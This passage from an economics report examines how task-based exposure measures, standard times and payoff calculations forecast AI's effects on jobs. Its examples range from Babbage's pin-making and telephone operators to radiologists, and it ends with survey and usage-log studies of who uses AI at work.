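| 2 | 15 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 60 | 6.0 | 0.2 |

When AI can do three of the six tasks, additive exposure is 0.50. In this model, automating those three could multiply output by eight or leave it unchanged, depending on the machine's quality. The value of automating one task also depends on which others the company has already automated. A machine as good as the worker used to be increases output when it takes over each of the first four tasks. Using it for the fifth reduces output, because with two tasks left the worker has 30 minutes for each and does it three times as well as before.

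Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way, and that workers' income can rise when a company automates part of a job. The eightfold increase depends on the assumption that doubling the time doubles the quality, without limit. That may be roughly true, over some range, of designing a building or advising a client, but it is clearly wrong for calculating a claim payment, because more time adds nothing once the amount is right.

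The tasks' success rates must still be multiplied for such work because errors accumulate. If the AI gets each of its three tasks right 95% of the time and the clerk makes no mistakes, 14% of the jobs will contain an error, which timing the tasks would not reveal.

Under the model, what remains of a job after automation also matters. aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, compares management consultants with lorry drivers. A consultant whose AI system analyses data and prepares slides can spend more time with clients. A long-haul driver does little besides drive, so a system that drives reliably leaves the driver with almost no work. The driver can therefore be at greater risk than the consultant, even with a lower exposure score. The share of time spent on each task would help identify such jobs, because it shows when one task fills most of the day, but it would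 not show whether the remaining work still requires a person.

### Who is good at the remaining work

A standard time hides differences between workers that matter when a job changes. Suppose two clerks each need 60 minutes for a batch of work. One spends 20 minutes on records and 40 on customers, and the other spends 40 on records and 20 on customers. If AI takes over the records, the first clerk needs 40 minutes and the second only 20. An analyst who averaged their times would predict 30 minutes for both.

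Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate how such differences could affect wages. They group about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories and use a language model to estimate how each occupation divides its time among them. A single category fills more than half of the time in only 2% of occupations. They then infer how good people are at different tasks from the jobs and wages recorded in a long-running US survey. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their wage in the first job gives some evidence of how well they code, and their wage in the second gives some evidence of how well they write.

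In the model, workers have to do all the tasks in their occupation, including those they are bad at. When AI automates one task, workers spend proportionally more time on the others. If AI automates record processing, office workers who are especially good at it lose their advantage, move to other occupations and earn less. Those who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who enter the occupation because they no longer need to be good with records.

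In the model, average wages in the most exposed occupations rise, but largely because different people now work in them. A forecaster who looked only at this average would miss the losses of those who left. These results are simulations based on past careers, and they depend on the language model's time shares, although Freund and Mann compared those with workers' time diaries. A single exposure score cannot describe what happens to people with different strengths, and that conclusion depends little on the modelling.

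Freund and Mann assume that the remaining tasks stay in one job, but a company could divide them differently. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that AI could change how companies combine tasks into jobs without automating any of them, by reducing the context lost when work passes between people. An insurer might have the same clerk take a customer's call and process the claim because notes from a colleague leave too much out. If AI produced a reliable summary of each call, the insurer could split the work between two people. Both jobs would change even though neither task would take less time. Gans also shows that a study that leaves out such changes can get the direction of AI's effect on wages wrong.

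### Work that is on no list

The sum of the timed pieces leaves out irregular work, which time study covers with a percentage allowance. That allowance shrinks along with the regular work, even when the irregular work does not. For the clerk's calls about missing invoices, it was 2% of the normal time of 4.40 minutes, or 0.088 minutes per claim. If AI halves the normal time to 2.20 minutes and the company keeps the 2% allowance, it allows only 0.044 minutes for the calls, although customers forget as many invoices as before. The correct allowance would be 4%.

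Estimates of time shares based on O\*NET have a different problem, because they assign all working time to the listed tasks. The seven-hour day that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use may not leave enough room for unlisted work. Suppose a clerk has an hour of breaks in an eight-hour day, works on listed tasks for 5.5 hours and spends the other 1.5 hours helping colleagues and sorting out problems. If 4 of the 5.5 hours are exposed, the method would put the exposed share of working time at 73%. If AI can't help with the unlisted work, the true share is 4 ÷ 7 = 57%. If much of the unlisted work is writing emails, which AI can help with, the estimate could instead be too low.

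Even a listed task can contain work that the list does not mention. In *Making Work Visible* (1995), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman described a law firm where lawyers thought coding documents for a database was mindless work. But the coders were judging what each document was and how to classify it. A task description based on the lawyers' view would have made the job look easier to automate than it was.

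AI usually handles the easy cases first, which leaves the exceptions to people and makes the old average time misleading for planning their work. Suppose an insurer receives 90 simple claims that take four minutes each and 10 difficult ones that take 30. The total is 660 minutes, or 6.6 minutes per claim. If AI processes all the simple claims, the clerks' remaining claims take 30 minutes each. Someone may also have to sort the simple claims from the difficult ones, and if this takes a minute per claim, the saving falls from 360 minutes to 260.

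Interruptions take time that belongs to no single task. A clerk who answers 20 calls a day and needs 90 seconds after each one to find the right place in a claim again loses half an hour a day. An observer might count that half-hour as claims processing, but it would disappear if AI answered the calls. AI can also add to this lost time, if a system that processes claims keeps interrupting the clerk with questions.

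A short element can take much longer when the person responsible for it no longer does the steps before it. In the simple claim, approving the payment and closing the file took only 0.50 minutes because the same clerk had just read the claim and checked the policy. If AI does everything except the approval, adding up the element times gives a saving of 3.50 minutes out of 4.00. But the clerk may still need to read the claim (0.80 minutes) and check the policy (1.10) before approving the payment, which reduces the saving to 1.60 minutes. If the clerk approves it without doing either, the insurer saves the full 3.50 minutes but no longer has a person checking the decision.

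### Modelling the connections

Defenders of task-based forecasting can reply that dividing a job into pieces is still the right way to start, and that the mistake is adding the pieces up. Project Ernestine supports them. Gray and colleagues divided the calls into much smaller pieces than the simple forecast did, and got a better answer because they also recorded which pieces depended on which. *GOMS Meets the Phone Company* concludes that doing the analysis earlier would have led to a redesign of the task instead of the workstation.

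The main obstacle is getting the data. For each job, a forecaster would need to know the usual order of the steps, which of them overlap, and what information each one needs from the others. The forecaster would also need to know how long it takes to hand over and check blocks of different lengths, how often the AI makes errors at each step, and whether an error at one step makes errors at later steps more likely. The calculations are easier. A job with 20 steps in a fixed order has only 210 possible blocks of consecutive steps, and Demirer and colleagues show that a program can find the fastest arrangement by comparing them.

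Time studies already contain part of this, because the analyst writes down the elements in order. Screen recordings and the time stamps in claims software could show how often clerks switch between tasks, go back to an earlier step or pass a file to a colleague. They would not show what a clerk was thinking about or why a file came back, so someone would also have to watch the clerks work and talk to them. Gray and colleagues needed a videotaped call for each of the 15 types and built 30 models, for a job in which most calls took less than a minute. Doing this for every occupation in O\*NET would be a huge undertaking, and different employers arrange the same occupation differently. Such a study is more realistic for a single company that wants to know what AI would do to one process.

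Even a complete model of the present job may not describe the new one. The telephone operators did the same job on both workstations, so Gray and colleagues could reuse most of the times they had measured. Demirer and colleagues also assume that the list of steps stays the same. If an insurer lets customers photograph the damage and has AI settle the claim while the customer is on the telephone, some of the old steps disappear and new ones replace them. Nobody can time the new steps until the insurer has tried them out.

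## What standard times say about the payoff from automating a job

Standard times are a good measure of how much labour a machine could replace, and therefore of how much money automating a job could save, but they are little help in judging how hard the machine would be to build. Telephone companies took about ninety years to replace operators whose work was repetitive and closely timed, and clothing factories with a standard time for every seam still need people to guide the cloth.

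### The payoff formula

The **labour content** of a product or service is the working time that goes into one unit of it. The yearly payoff from automating some or all of that work is:

**payoff = (units per year × time saved per unit × labour cost per hour) − yearly cost of the system**

Automating a job cannot save more time than the job's labour content, so the labour content limits the payoff from saving labour. The labour cost per hour is everything the employer pays, including for breaks and holidays, divided by the hours people actually work. The cost of the system includes the purchase price spread over its useful life, running costs, maintenance and any extra errors.

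Suppose an insurer is considering AI for simple claims, which take a clerk 4.00 minutes by hand. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, a clerk who used AI and checked the results needed 2.40 minutes, and the share of claims with an error rose from 2% to 3%. Assume a clerk costs $30 an hour, correcting an error takes an hour, the AI costs 10 cents a claim to run, and the software costs $90,000 a year to build and maintain.

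| | 100,000 claims a year | 300,000 claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present labour cost | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Labour saved | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Extra errors | −$30,000 | −$90,000 |
| Running cost | −$10,000 | −$30,000 |
| Software | −$90,000 | −$90,000 |
| **Payoff** | **−$50,000** | **$30,000** |

The insurer breaks even at 225,000 claims a year. Even the larger insurer gains only $30,000 from automating work that costs it $600,000.

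An error in the standard time can cause a proportionally much larger error in the expected payoff. Suppose the insurer's records give 5.00 minutes per claim by hand, which is 25% too high. The insurer would then expect to save 2.60 minutes per claim instead of 1.60, and at 300,000 claims it would expect a payoff of $180,000, six times the true figure.

The employer also has to be able to use the time saved. A clerk who processes 20 of these claims a day saves 32 minutes. An insurer with one clerk will probably keep paying the same wage, so it gains only if the clerk does something useful with the half-hour. An insurer that processes 300,000 claims a year saves 8,000 hours, or the work of about five clerks, which it could turn into lower staff costs or more output.

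### Babbage's table of pin-making

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, worked out labour costs in this way decades before Taylor. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he lists the time and labour cost of each process in making a pound of pins, or 5,546 of them. The shares in this table follow from his figures:

| Process | Hours | Share of time | Cost in pence | Share of cost |
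|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the wire | 0.36 | 5% | 1.25 | 10% |
| Straightening | 0.60 | 8% | 0.43 | 3% |
| Pointing | 0.30 | 4% | 1.78 | 14% |
| Twisting and cutting heads | 0.08 | 1% | 0.23 | 2% |
| Fixing the heads | 4.00 | 52% | 5.00 | 39% |
| Tinning | 0.21 | 3% | 1.00 | 8% |
| Papering | 2.13 | 28% | 3.20 | 25% |
| **Total** | **7.69** | | **12.87** | |

The 7.69 hours is the combined time of ten people who worked on the pins in succession. An old newspaper article, *Manufacture of Pens and Pins*, says that ten people had to work seven and a half hours to make a pound of pins, which a reader could easily misread as 75 hours of labour.

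The table shows why the formula needs wages as well as times. Straightening took twice as long as pointing but cost only a quarter as much, because a woman and a girl straightened the wire while a well-paid man did the pointing.

Babbage himself seems to have confused share of time with share of cost. He calculated that cutting the time for fixing the heads by a quarter would reduce the expense of making pins by about 13%, which is a quarter of that step's 52% share of the time. He should have used its 39% share of the cost, which gives a reduction of just under 10%.

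In his figures for French pin-making, the person who turned the wheel for the pointer earned less per day than the pointer but cost more per pin, because the employer also paid the wheel-turner for the hours when the pointer was away at another factory. A standard time for turning the wheel would leave out this idle time, but a machine that turned the wheel would save the employer from paying for it.

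Babbage goes on to describe an American machine that cut, pointed and headed pins automatically. His table can give a rough idea of what such a machine was worth. According to *Patent Model of a Pin Making Machine*, from the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History, one machine by the American physician John Howe could make 24,000 pins in an 11-hour day. At Babbage's rates, straightening, pointing and heading that many pins by hand would take 21.5 hours and cost 32 pence.

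Whether Howe's machine would save money at these wages depends on who tends it. A man paid the wire drawer's wage of 39 pence a day would cost more than the labour he replaced if he tended only one machine. A woman paid the 12 pence a day that Babbage gives for straightening would cost 20 pence a day less than that labour, leaving £25 over 300 working days to cover the machine, its power and its repairs.

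The machine in Babbage's book also made the heads differently. Workers made each head from a separate piece of twisted wire and hammered it onto the pin, whereas the machine pressed the head out of the end of the pin. A reader could see from the four hours for fixing the heads that most of the labour went into that step, but could not tell from the table that a machine could do without it.

Automating a job can be worthwhile for speed as well as for saving labour. Babbage thought machinery could be worth extra expense when speed matters, and gave the example of newspapers, which had to print parliamentary debates that ended at three or four in the morning.

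### Bakers and computer vision

Svanberg, Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), which asks when it would pay to replace people with computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. One of their examples is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. O\*NET data suggest that checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's work. The labour at stake is therefore:

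**0.06 × 5 × $48,000 = $14,400 a year**

This was far less than the cost of building and maintaining a vision system, so the bakery would do better to keep checking by eye. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at the costs of the time, only 23% of the wages US businesses paid for vision work went to tasks worth automating.

The result depends heavily on scale. A chain with 1,000 bakers could save up to $2.9 million a year, and a software company could sell one system to hundreds of small bakeries. The cost has probably fallen since 2024, because a bakery can now send photographs to a general-purpose AI model instead of paying for a custom system. But the bakers would have to take the photographs, which would use up some of the time saved.

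The 6% is also uncertain, because O\*NET doesn't record how long tasks take. If checking ingredients takes only 1% of a baker's day, the labour that automation could save is worth $2,400.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examines when it pays to automate only part of a task. Suppose a factory spends $100,000 a year on labour to inspect products. A system that does all the inspection costs $90,000 a year, and one that handles only the easy cases, which take up 80% of the inspection time, costs $40,000. Full automation would save the factory $10,000 a year. Partial automation would save $40,000, because the system would replace $80,000 of labour.

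To apply this to real jobs, researchers need to know how much of each task is visual. The 2026 paper uses a language model to estimate this, and the model's instructions include an example in which the visual part of marking students' work gets 4 of 15 importance points, or 27%. If that part took 10% of the time, the estimate of the labour at stake would be 2.7 times the true figure. Element times from a time study would avoid this error, at least for work that repeats closely enough to time.

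### Telephone operators

The payoff formula made switchboard operators look like an excellent target for automation. They did an enormous volume of short, repetitive work, and they once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, when AT&T was the largest American company for most of the twentieth century. Even at the time of Project Ernestine, saving one second per call was worth millions of dollars a year.

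Yet replacing telephone operators took decades. According to Conversable Economist's *telephone operators the elimination of a job* (2024), inventors had developed automatic switching by the 1880s, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and did not phase out the last manual switchboards until 1978. The Richmond Fed dates the opening of the first fully automated office in the Bell System, AT&T's group of local companies, to December 1921.

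Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, investigated the delay and found that call switching was tied to nearly every other activity in AT&T's business, so the company had to adapt both its operations and the new technology before it could begin automating. For example, callers needed telephones with dials and numbers to dial, and the company needed another way to record calls for billing. A time study of an operator connecting a call would have shown none of this work.

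The formula better explains where AT&T automated once it had started. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, as one would expect when fixed costs are high. Automatic switching spread as the technology improved and local markets grew.

But some small telephone companies automated well before AT&T. Most early customers with automatic calling lived in small towns and rural areas and used independent companies. Small networks were technically easier to automate because the number of possible pairs of callers grows much faster than the number of subscribers. Five subscribers can form 10 pairs, 100 can form 4,950, and 10,000 can form about 50 million. Equipment makers did not need a separate circuit for every pair, but the cost per customer still rose as networks grew. In Conversable Economist's *telephone switchboard operators rise and fall*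 (2020), Mueller says that digital switching fully solved this problem only in the 1960s. So the big cities had the most labour to save and the hardest technical problem.

Dialling also moved part of the work from operators to callers. An analyst who counted only the operators' time would have treated this as a pure saving, because AT&T did not pay its customers to dial.

AT&T's savings did not indicate what happened to the operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* used linked census records to follow them from 1920 to 1940, when AT&T automated more than half of the US network. Operators whose exchanges were automated were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of the labour force ten years later. Young women who entered the job market after automation were as likely to be employed as those who entered before it, because other clerical and service employment had grown.

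### Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, such as X-rays and CT scans. A forecast about their jobs depends on how much of their day they spend reading images, as well as on how well AI can read them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2019 the investor Vinod Khosla said that radiologists still practising in ten years would be "causing deaths". Both were thinking of how well AI could read images.

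In a 2012 study, an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area for about 154 hours (Yee 2013, *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images*). The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images, 12.7% deciding how technicians should carry out scans, and 43.8% on other work, such as performing procedures, teaching and consulting other doctors. The remaining 7.1% was personal time. On these figures, an AI system that read every image perfectly, with nobody checking it, would save at most 36.4% of the radiologists' time.

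A broader definition of reading nearly doubles that limit. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, combined the Vancouver study of 14 radiologists with observations of a single trainee brain radiologist, giving the two studies equal weight despite their different sizes. The combined estimate put 66.7% of working time in the category "perform and interpret the study", which includes procedures as well as reading and reporting.

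Langlotz then estimated how 15 uses of AI would affect each task over five years. He multiplied the effects together to avoid counting the same minutes twice. For example, he assumed that AI would take over half of mammogram interpretation and that drafting reports automatically would save 20% of the remaining interpretation time. These two changes leave 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original time. He predicts that AI could cut radiologists' total hours by 33%, with a range from 14% to 49%.

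Some of the assumptions are probably too generous. There is evidence that AI can identify up to half of mammograms as almost certainly normal, but normal mammograms may be quicker to read. If they take one minute each and the rest take three, handing that half to AI saves only a quarter of the reading time. Langlotz also had no measurements for many tasks and relied on his own judgement.

Detection software can add work. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* found that each mark an older system placed on a mammogram was associated with a 4.35% longer reading time. For a mammogram that would take 120 seconds to read without marks, that is about five more seconds for one mark. The software may have marked more places on difficult images, so the marks may not have caused all of the delay.

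Langlotz expects growth in the number of scans to more than offset the 33% reduction, and concludes that radiologists are unlikely to lose their jobs. His figures do not quite support the first claim. He says the number of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled in ten years. Doubling in ten years means growth of 41% in five, and 0.67 × 1.41 = 0.95, so radiologists would still work about 5% fewer hours. They would work 21% more hours with the 14% reduction, and 28% fewer with the 49% reduction. His conclusion about jobs is more convincing, because most places are short of radiologists and hospitals are unlikely to adopt all 15 uses of AI within five years.

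The predicted job losses have not happened so far. Langlotz describes the number of radiologists as fairly static, even though more than three-quarters of the AI devices cleared by US regulators are for radiology. He thinks the detection and triage tools now on the market have little effect on workload. In the column *Balancing the Load*, Siddiqui (2026) puts the growth in medical imaging data at three times the growth in the number of radiologists. The figure measures data rather than working time, but it fits Langlotz's account of a profession under pressure from rising demand.

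The payoff formula takes the number of units as given, which is a weakness when demand is growing this fast. A hospital that cuts the time per scan by a third may do more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists.

### Sewing and factory robots

For decades, clothing factories have set standard times for individual sewing operations, such as attaching a collar or closing a side seam. Some machines now automate a whole operation, such as making a buttonhole or attaching a pocket. For most seams, a person still picks up the pieces of cloth, lines them up and guides them under the needle.

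One reason is that cloth is hard for machines to handle. It stretches, folds and sticks to the next layer, so its shape may differ each time a robot picks it up. Another is low wages. Suppose a factory sews 2 million shirts a year at 15 minutes each, or 500,000 hours of labour. That labour costs $1 million at $2 an hour and $10 million at $20 an hour. The standard time is the same, but the factory could afford a far more expensive machine at the higher wage.

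Robots have recently become better at handling objects. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that controls robots using camera images and plain-language instructions. The company says the model helps robots handle everyday tools and delicate, flexible objects, according to *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids* (Daws, 2026).

In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins in the order the production line needed them and placed them in containers, succeeding 96% of the time. But the Chinese news report *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) notes that the trial was only a proof of concept and that Google has not disclosed how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving.

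An analyst could use predetermined motion times to work out how much labour the human job takes without visiting the factory. The payoff also depends on the missing figures and on what happens when the robot fails. Suppose a worker picks 1,000 brackets in a shift at 10 seconds each, which takes 2.8 hours. A robot that fails on 4% of them makes 40 mistakes. If a person can fix each mistake in a minute, the fixes take 40 minutes, about a quarter of the time saved. If each mistake stops a line of 50 people for a minute, the factory loses 33 hours of labour, far more than the 2.8 hours the robot saves.

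The robot's usefulness also depends on whether the 96% is the success rate for each bracket or for a full container. If it is the rate for each bracket and failures are independent, only 66% of containers with ten brackets would be correct (0.96¹⁰), which would make the robot much less useful.

How long a physical task takes a person is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a robot. Screwing in a light bulb takes a person about as long as unscrewing it. In tests of an earlier Google DeepMind model, a humanoid robot succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a bulb but only 36% at screwing one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It succeeded only 40% of the time on a task with a ziplock bag, which a person can seal in a few seconds. These figures date from July 2026, and the November model is better at some tasks. Mertens and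 colleagues found that duration is also a weak guide to AI's success at text-based work.

Better robot software could change the payoff even where it does not raise the success rate. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that one of its models could adapt to a new robot with a few hours of data. If models become able to learn new tasks with as little data, the fixed cost of setting up a robot will fall, and robots will pay off at smaller volumes.

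### Whether timing work makes it easier to automate

Standard times may be more closely related to technical difficulty than these cases suggest. An engineer designing a machine to do a job needs much of what an analyst establishes before timing it, such as a fixed method and countable units of work.

Babbage made a similar argument about the division of labour. He wrote that once a factory has reduced each process to the use of a simple tool, an inventor can make a machine by combining the tools and driving them with a single source of power. Marx, in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, partly agreed and added that dividing the work had also created the simple tools.

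Babbage's best example involves mental work. After the Revolution, the French government commissioned a huge set of mathematical tables from Gaspard de Prony, who organised the calculations like a pin factory. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight others turned these into numerical instructions, and between 60 and 80 people did the additions and subtractions. Nine-tenths of this last group knew no arithmetic beyond this, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who did. Babbage was building a calculating engine, and he expected such a machine to replace the whole group but not the mathematicians.

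A standard time, whatever its length, can be a sign that work is suitable for automation, because such work has a fixed method and countable results. An insurer with a prescribed procedure for simple claims can write that procedure into software and test the software on old claims, whether the standard time is 5 minutes or 15.

Automating standardised tasks may also pay off less than automating other tasks. Factories have been standardising work and buying machines for well over a century, so people no longer do many of the standardised tasks that were easy to automate. The ones that remain, like guiding cloth under a needle, are often those that earlier machines couldn't do or that people do too cheaply for a machine to be worth buying.

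The link between standardisation and automation is probably also weaker for today's AI than it was for Babbage's engine, which could only follow a fixed procedure. Language models can draft a letter or summarise a meeting without anyone first writing down the steps. A job with no standard time may therefore be just as open to automation as one that engineers have timed for decades, even though nobody has measured how much labour it takes.

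## Whether exposure measures predict AI use and employment

Exposure scores predict moderately well which occupations use AI, but poorly which workers do. The better scores account for about half of the differences in use between occupations, but people doing the same tasks in the same job often differ in whether they use AI. The link between exposure and employment is clearest for workers aged 22 to 25, whose numbers in exposed occupations have fallen since 2022. None of the studies below reports testing whether time-share weights predict use or employment better than simple weights.

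### Counting the tasks people use Claude for

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what AI could do with Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. A task counts as covered if it is exposed, with or without further software, and Claude's work-related traffic contains enough examples of it. A covered task gets full weight if people hand the whole task to Claude and half weight if they work on it with Claude. An occupation's observed exposure is the basic sum with coverage in place of the exposure score.

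Suppose a clerk's job is 50% entering claims, which companies have automated with Claude, 10% drafting letters with Claude's help, and 40% handling telephone calls without it. The job's observed exposure is (0.5 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.55.

In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of the work is exposed in theory, but Claude covers only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%, and data entry keyers have 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no coverage. Only 3% of Claude use was for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as unexposed, so people rarely use AI for tasks with that rating. A high rating is a much less reliable sign that people do use AI for a task. Authorising drug refills, for example, has the top rating, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it.

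A task counts as covered once there is enough Claude traffic for it, whether one programmer in ten uses Claude for it or all of them do. A coverage of 75% therefore does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of programmers' work.

Massenkoff and McCrory compared their measure with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, while Eloundou and colleagues' ratings alone show no such relationship. This is weak evidence that the measure predicts employment, because the projections are forecasts too. Massenkoff and McCrory say that past projections added little to a simple extrapolation of trends.

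They also found that the unemployment gap between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Their method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point, so a smaller effect may have gone unnoticed. McCrory's July 2026 update still found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*.

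### What workers report

For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 13,920 employed Americans in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each person saw the ten most important work activities for their occupation, ticked those they do, and then ticked those for which they regularly use generative AI. The activities come from O\*NET but are shorter and more general than its task statements.

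By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used it. The share was also below half for about 97% of activities, and below 70% for every activity.

Bick and colleagues then checked how well older exposure scores predict these answers. Three of the scores use the same GPT-4 ratings and differ only in how much credit they give to integration-dependent exposure:

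| Credit for work that needs further software | Differences in use between occupations explained |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Half | 40% |
| Full | 50% |

Full credit fits best, which makes sense now that much of this software exists. But the comparison tests only how well the scores rank occupations, and a score can rank them well while greatly overstating how much work AI affects. A 2021 measure by Felten and colleagues fits slightly better than all three, at 53%. It is based on the abilities an occupation requires and does not score separate tasks.

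Clerical workers use AI much less than the full-credit score predicts. Predicted use is 61% for insurance claims clerks and 54% for receptionists, but actual use is 34% and 8%. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality, compliance rules and standardised procedures limit clerks' use of AI, and that clerks may have little to gain from experimenting. Some of the largest gaps where use exceeds the prediction look like sampling error. The survey puts use among construction equipment operators at 61%, against a prediction of 20%, but the analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With 20 people, the margin of error would be about 21 points either way.

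The survey and the Claude records also differ. Claude covers 67% of data entry keyers' work, but only 27% of keyers say they use generative AI. Both figures could be right, because if a company builds Claude into software that reads forms, that use appears in Anthropic's records but keyers have no reason to report it. A survey of workers also misses anyone whose job the software has already replaced.

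### Different people, same job

Occupation explains about 18% of the variation in whether people use AI at work, and an occupation's exposure score alone explains about 8%. When use is measured for each activity separately, the activity explains 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, and the activity and the worker's identity together explain 44%. Some people therefore use AI for many of their activities and others for almost none. Age, sex, race and education account for very little of this difference.

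Bick and colleagues think experience is part of the reason. Current users who were also using AI six months earlier use it for 0.4 more activities than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 that people do. Workers also use AI more for a given activity if AI is popular for their other activities. The researchers estimate that a 10-point rise in use for the other activities raises use for the given one by 5 to 7 points. They interpret this as learning that carries over between activities. This interpretation relies on the assumption that, within a broad occupation, people whose work suits AI are not keener on it to begin with. Employers could also produce the same pattern by buying AI for only some teams.

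These differences change what an average exposure score can tell a forecaster. Bick and colleagues' model of the gain from AI includes the share of workers who use it, which the basic sum leaves out. In terms of time:

**average time saved = time share × share of workers using AI × fraction of time saved**

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that 68% of a claims clerk's time is exposed to AI. If AI halved the time that work takes and every clerk used it, the average saving would be 34% of the week. If only the 34% of clerks who now use AI did so, the average would be about 12%, with about a third of clerks saving 34% of their week and the rest saving nothing.

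As with frequency and duration, multiplying the averages gives the wrong result if the two are related, which happens here when AI users and non-users divide their time differently. Suppose half of the clerks write letters for three hours a day and all use AI, while the other half write for one hour and never use it. The average clerk writes for two hours and half of clerks use AI, so multiplying gives one hour of AI-assisted writing per clerk. The true average is an hour and a half. Bick and colleagues recorded whether people do an activity but not for how long, so we can't correct this error with their data. Adding a question about hours to the same survey would help a great deal.

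### Changing the platform

Occupations' shares of Claude use differ widely from their shares of US jobs. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of jobs but 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 52% of the traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of jobs but 0.7% of the consumer conversations.

In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) built ten exposure measures from the logs of Claude and Microsoft's Copilot and put each into the same regression, using 13.1 million survey records of American workers from 2015 to 2024. Two of the measures adjust for the mix of users. With the other eight, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure is associated with a fall of 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points in the employment rate after 2022. The largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest.

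Yin and Ogut present this range as the effect of changing the platform, but the lowest and highest estimates both come from Claude's consumer service, one from December 2024 and the other from February 2026. A researcher could therefore nearly double the estimate by using newer logs from the same service. When Yin and Ogut rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's measure separately for consumers and businesses, the estimates had opposite signs, but none of the estimates for businesses was statistically distinguishable from zero.

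To adjust for the mix of users, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by its over-representation on the platform:

**over-representation = share of conversations ÷ share of employment**

This ratio is 32.3 ÷ 3.4 = 9.5 for computer and mathematical occupations as a group and 0.7 ÷ 8.8 = 0.08 for food preparation. Reweighting shrinks the employment estimate from 0.14 points to 0.01 (93%) for Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, and from 0.19 to 0.11 (42%) for Copilot.

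The correction probably goes too far. Programmers may be over-represented partly because Claude is more useful to them than to cooks, and dividing by 9.5 removes that real difference along with the bias. After reweighting, cashiers are among the most exposed occupations, which is hard to believe. Yin and Ogut accept that for a measure made only of conversation shares, the correction leaves only the size of each occupation. They treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range, which is more sensible than choosing either. The same caution applies to Mouchel and colleagues' index, whose weights they fitted to Claude use.

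The choice of data matters even more for projected job growth. Yin and Ogut repeated Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison with other measures of exposure or use:

| Measure | Change in projected growth, 2024–34, per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory's measure | −0.70 points |
| The same measure, reweighted | −0.38 points |
| Copilot logs | −1.50 points |
| ChatGPT logs, by broad occupational group | +1.74 points |
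| Workers' own reports of using AI | +1.67 points |

The last row shows that the government expects faster growth in occupations where more people say they use AI. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that exposure means risk, but many of these occupations are professional jobs, which may be growing for other reasons.

### Exposure spread over a job or concentrated in it

Two occupations with the same average exposure can fare differently. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, looked at how AI affected jobs at publicly traded US companies from 2014 to 2023. They searched online CVs for people who described building AI for their employer, extracted more than a million uses of AI, and matched these to O\*NET tasks with similar wording. They then calculated two numbers for each occupation in each company:

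**average exposure = sum over all tasks of (weight × task exposure)**

**concentration = sum over all tasks of (weight × (task exposure − average exposure)²)**

Over five years, a one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of a company's employment by about 14.5%, while a one-standard-deviation rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5%. To estimate these causal effects, Hampole and colleagues relied on some companies' long history of recruiting from universities that later produced many AI specialists, which made AI cheaper for those companies to adopt.

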